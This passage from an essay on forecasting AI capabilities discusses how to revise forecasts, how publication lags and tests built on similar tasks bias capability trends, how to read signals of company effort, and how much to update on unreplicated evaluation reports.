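Forecasts about AI can go out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. She had extrapolated the long-run trend and raised the estimate in case the faster recent rate continued. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. She revised them even though she distrusted the exact figure of 12 hours.

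Scheduled reviews would also have prevented much of the neglect that left old Metaculus forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis in place. Reviewing once a quarter is probably often enough, because the trends in the worked example separate by only a third of a doubling in three months. Revising after every launch risks the overreaction to noise that Augenblick and Rabin measured. Revising between reviews makes sense after a large surprise from a source with unusual access. Lifland and colleagues treated METR's November report that way when they moved their dates to 2027 within five days.

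Tests need updating as well as forecasts. When METR changed its tasks, it re-tested only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some old ones were no longer available. Adding new results to an old series without re-testing any models could make the trend appear to bend when the pace of progress hasn't changed. The safest practice is to run several older models on the new tasks, check that their scores keep the same order and spacing, and allow for a larger error where they don't.

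Any public series of results lags when companies hold some back. METR completed its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. If time horizons double every four months, the frontier moves by about 0.4 doublings in that time, so a forecaster who treats the newest published result as current will always be somewhat behind. She can adjust for the usual lag, but the lag may change. For example, if a company started keeping its best models for its own use, its progress would seem to outsiders to have slowed.

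### Precursors and effort

People who had followed the smaller signs found METR's November result less surprising. In September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly in November because he had already made the major changes. He was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

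Precursors of a turning point are easy to find in hindsight. To learn how well they predict one, a forecaster has to record possible precursors as they appear and keep the ones that turn out to be false alarms. Even then, the record will include only what companies choose to publish, and companies have commercial reasons to publicise successes.

Changes in effort were informative in Go, where a large company's interest brought the date forward, and when OpenAI spent about ten million dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem. For AI models in general, the obvious measure of effort is the computing power a company uses for training, but Kaplan writes that public estimates of it have typically been too high. He says Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains.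 Someone who inferred progress from the size of data centres would have missed the contribution of algorithms, and might have attributed the speed-up to computing power that Anthropic never used.

The problems that companies assign their best models to, and the share of company research those models do, are better signs of effort. Companies choose what to disclose about both, and their disclosures are a form of advertising. An announcement that a company has put a large team on a problem should raise the estimated chance of a result within a year or two, but it is little evidence of whether the method will carry over to other problems.

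### Independent repetition

In the older reversals, outside checks separated the British measurement on T-3 from the press conferences about cold fusion. AI results need outside checks too, but repeating a measurement with similar tasks adds less evidence than it seems to. METR's time horizons, Epoch's index and Anthropic's version of that index all rely heavily on programming and mathematics. If companies train their models heavily on those subjects, all three trends will bend upward together, and their agreement may be little stronger evidence than a single trend.

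Testing models on real work is more informative. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Two of the six were the models at the top of Epoch's index. This does not contradict the index, because models can improve quickly and still fall short of a demanding standard. Hong's result covers only one date, so detecting a change of pace would require repeating the same tasks with later models.

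No outsider can repeat a measurement on an unreleased model. The closest substitute would be a second evaluator with the same access as METR, working independently and free to disagree with it publicly. METR could see the evidence only because Anthropic allowed it, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic partly repeated each other's measurements by publishing the same kind of loss curve within a few weeks. The loss levels may not be comparable if the companies used different texts, but the dates at which the curves bend should be.

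How far forecasters should revise their estimates before a report is replicated depends on how often such reports are wrong. If a report of acceleration would appear one time in five even when nothing had changed, it can raise the odds of acceleration by a factor of five at most, however dramatic it is. The forecaster who began at 30% should go no higher than 68%. A second report whose errors are independent of the first could take her to 91%. If the second team used the same tasks on the same company's models, she should stay close to 68%.
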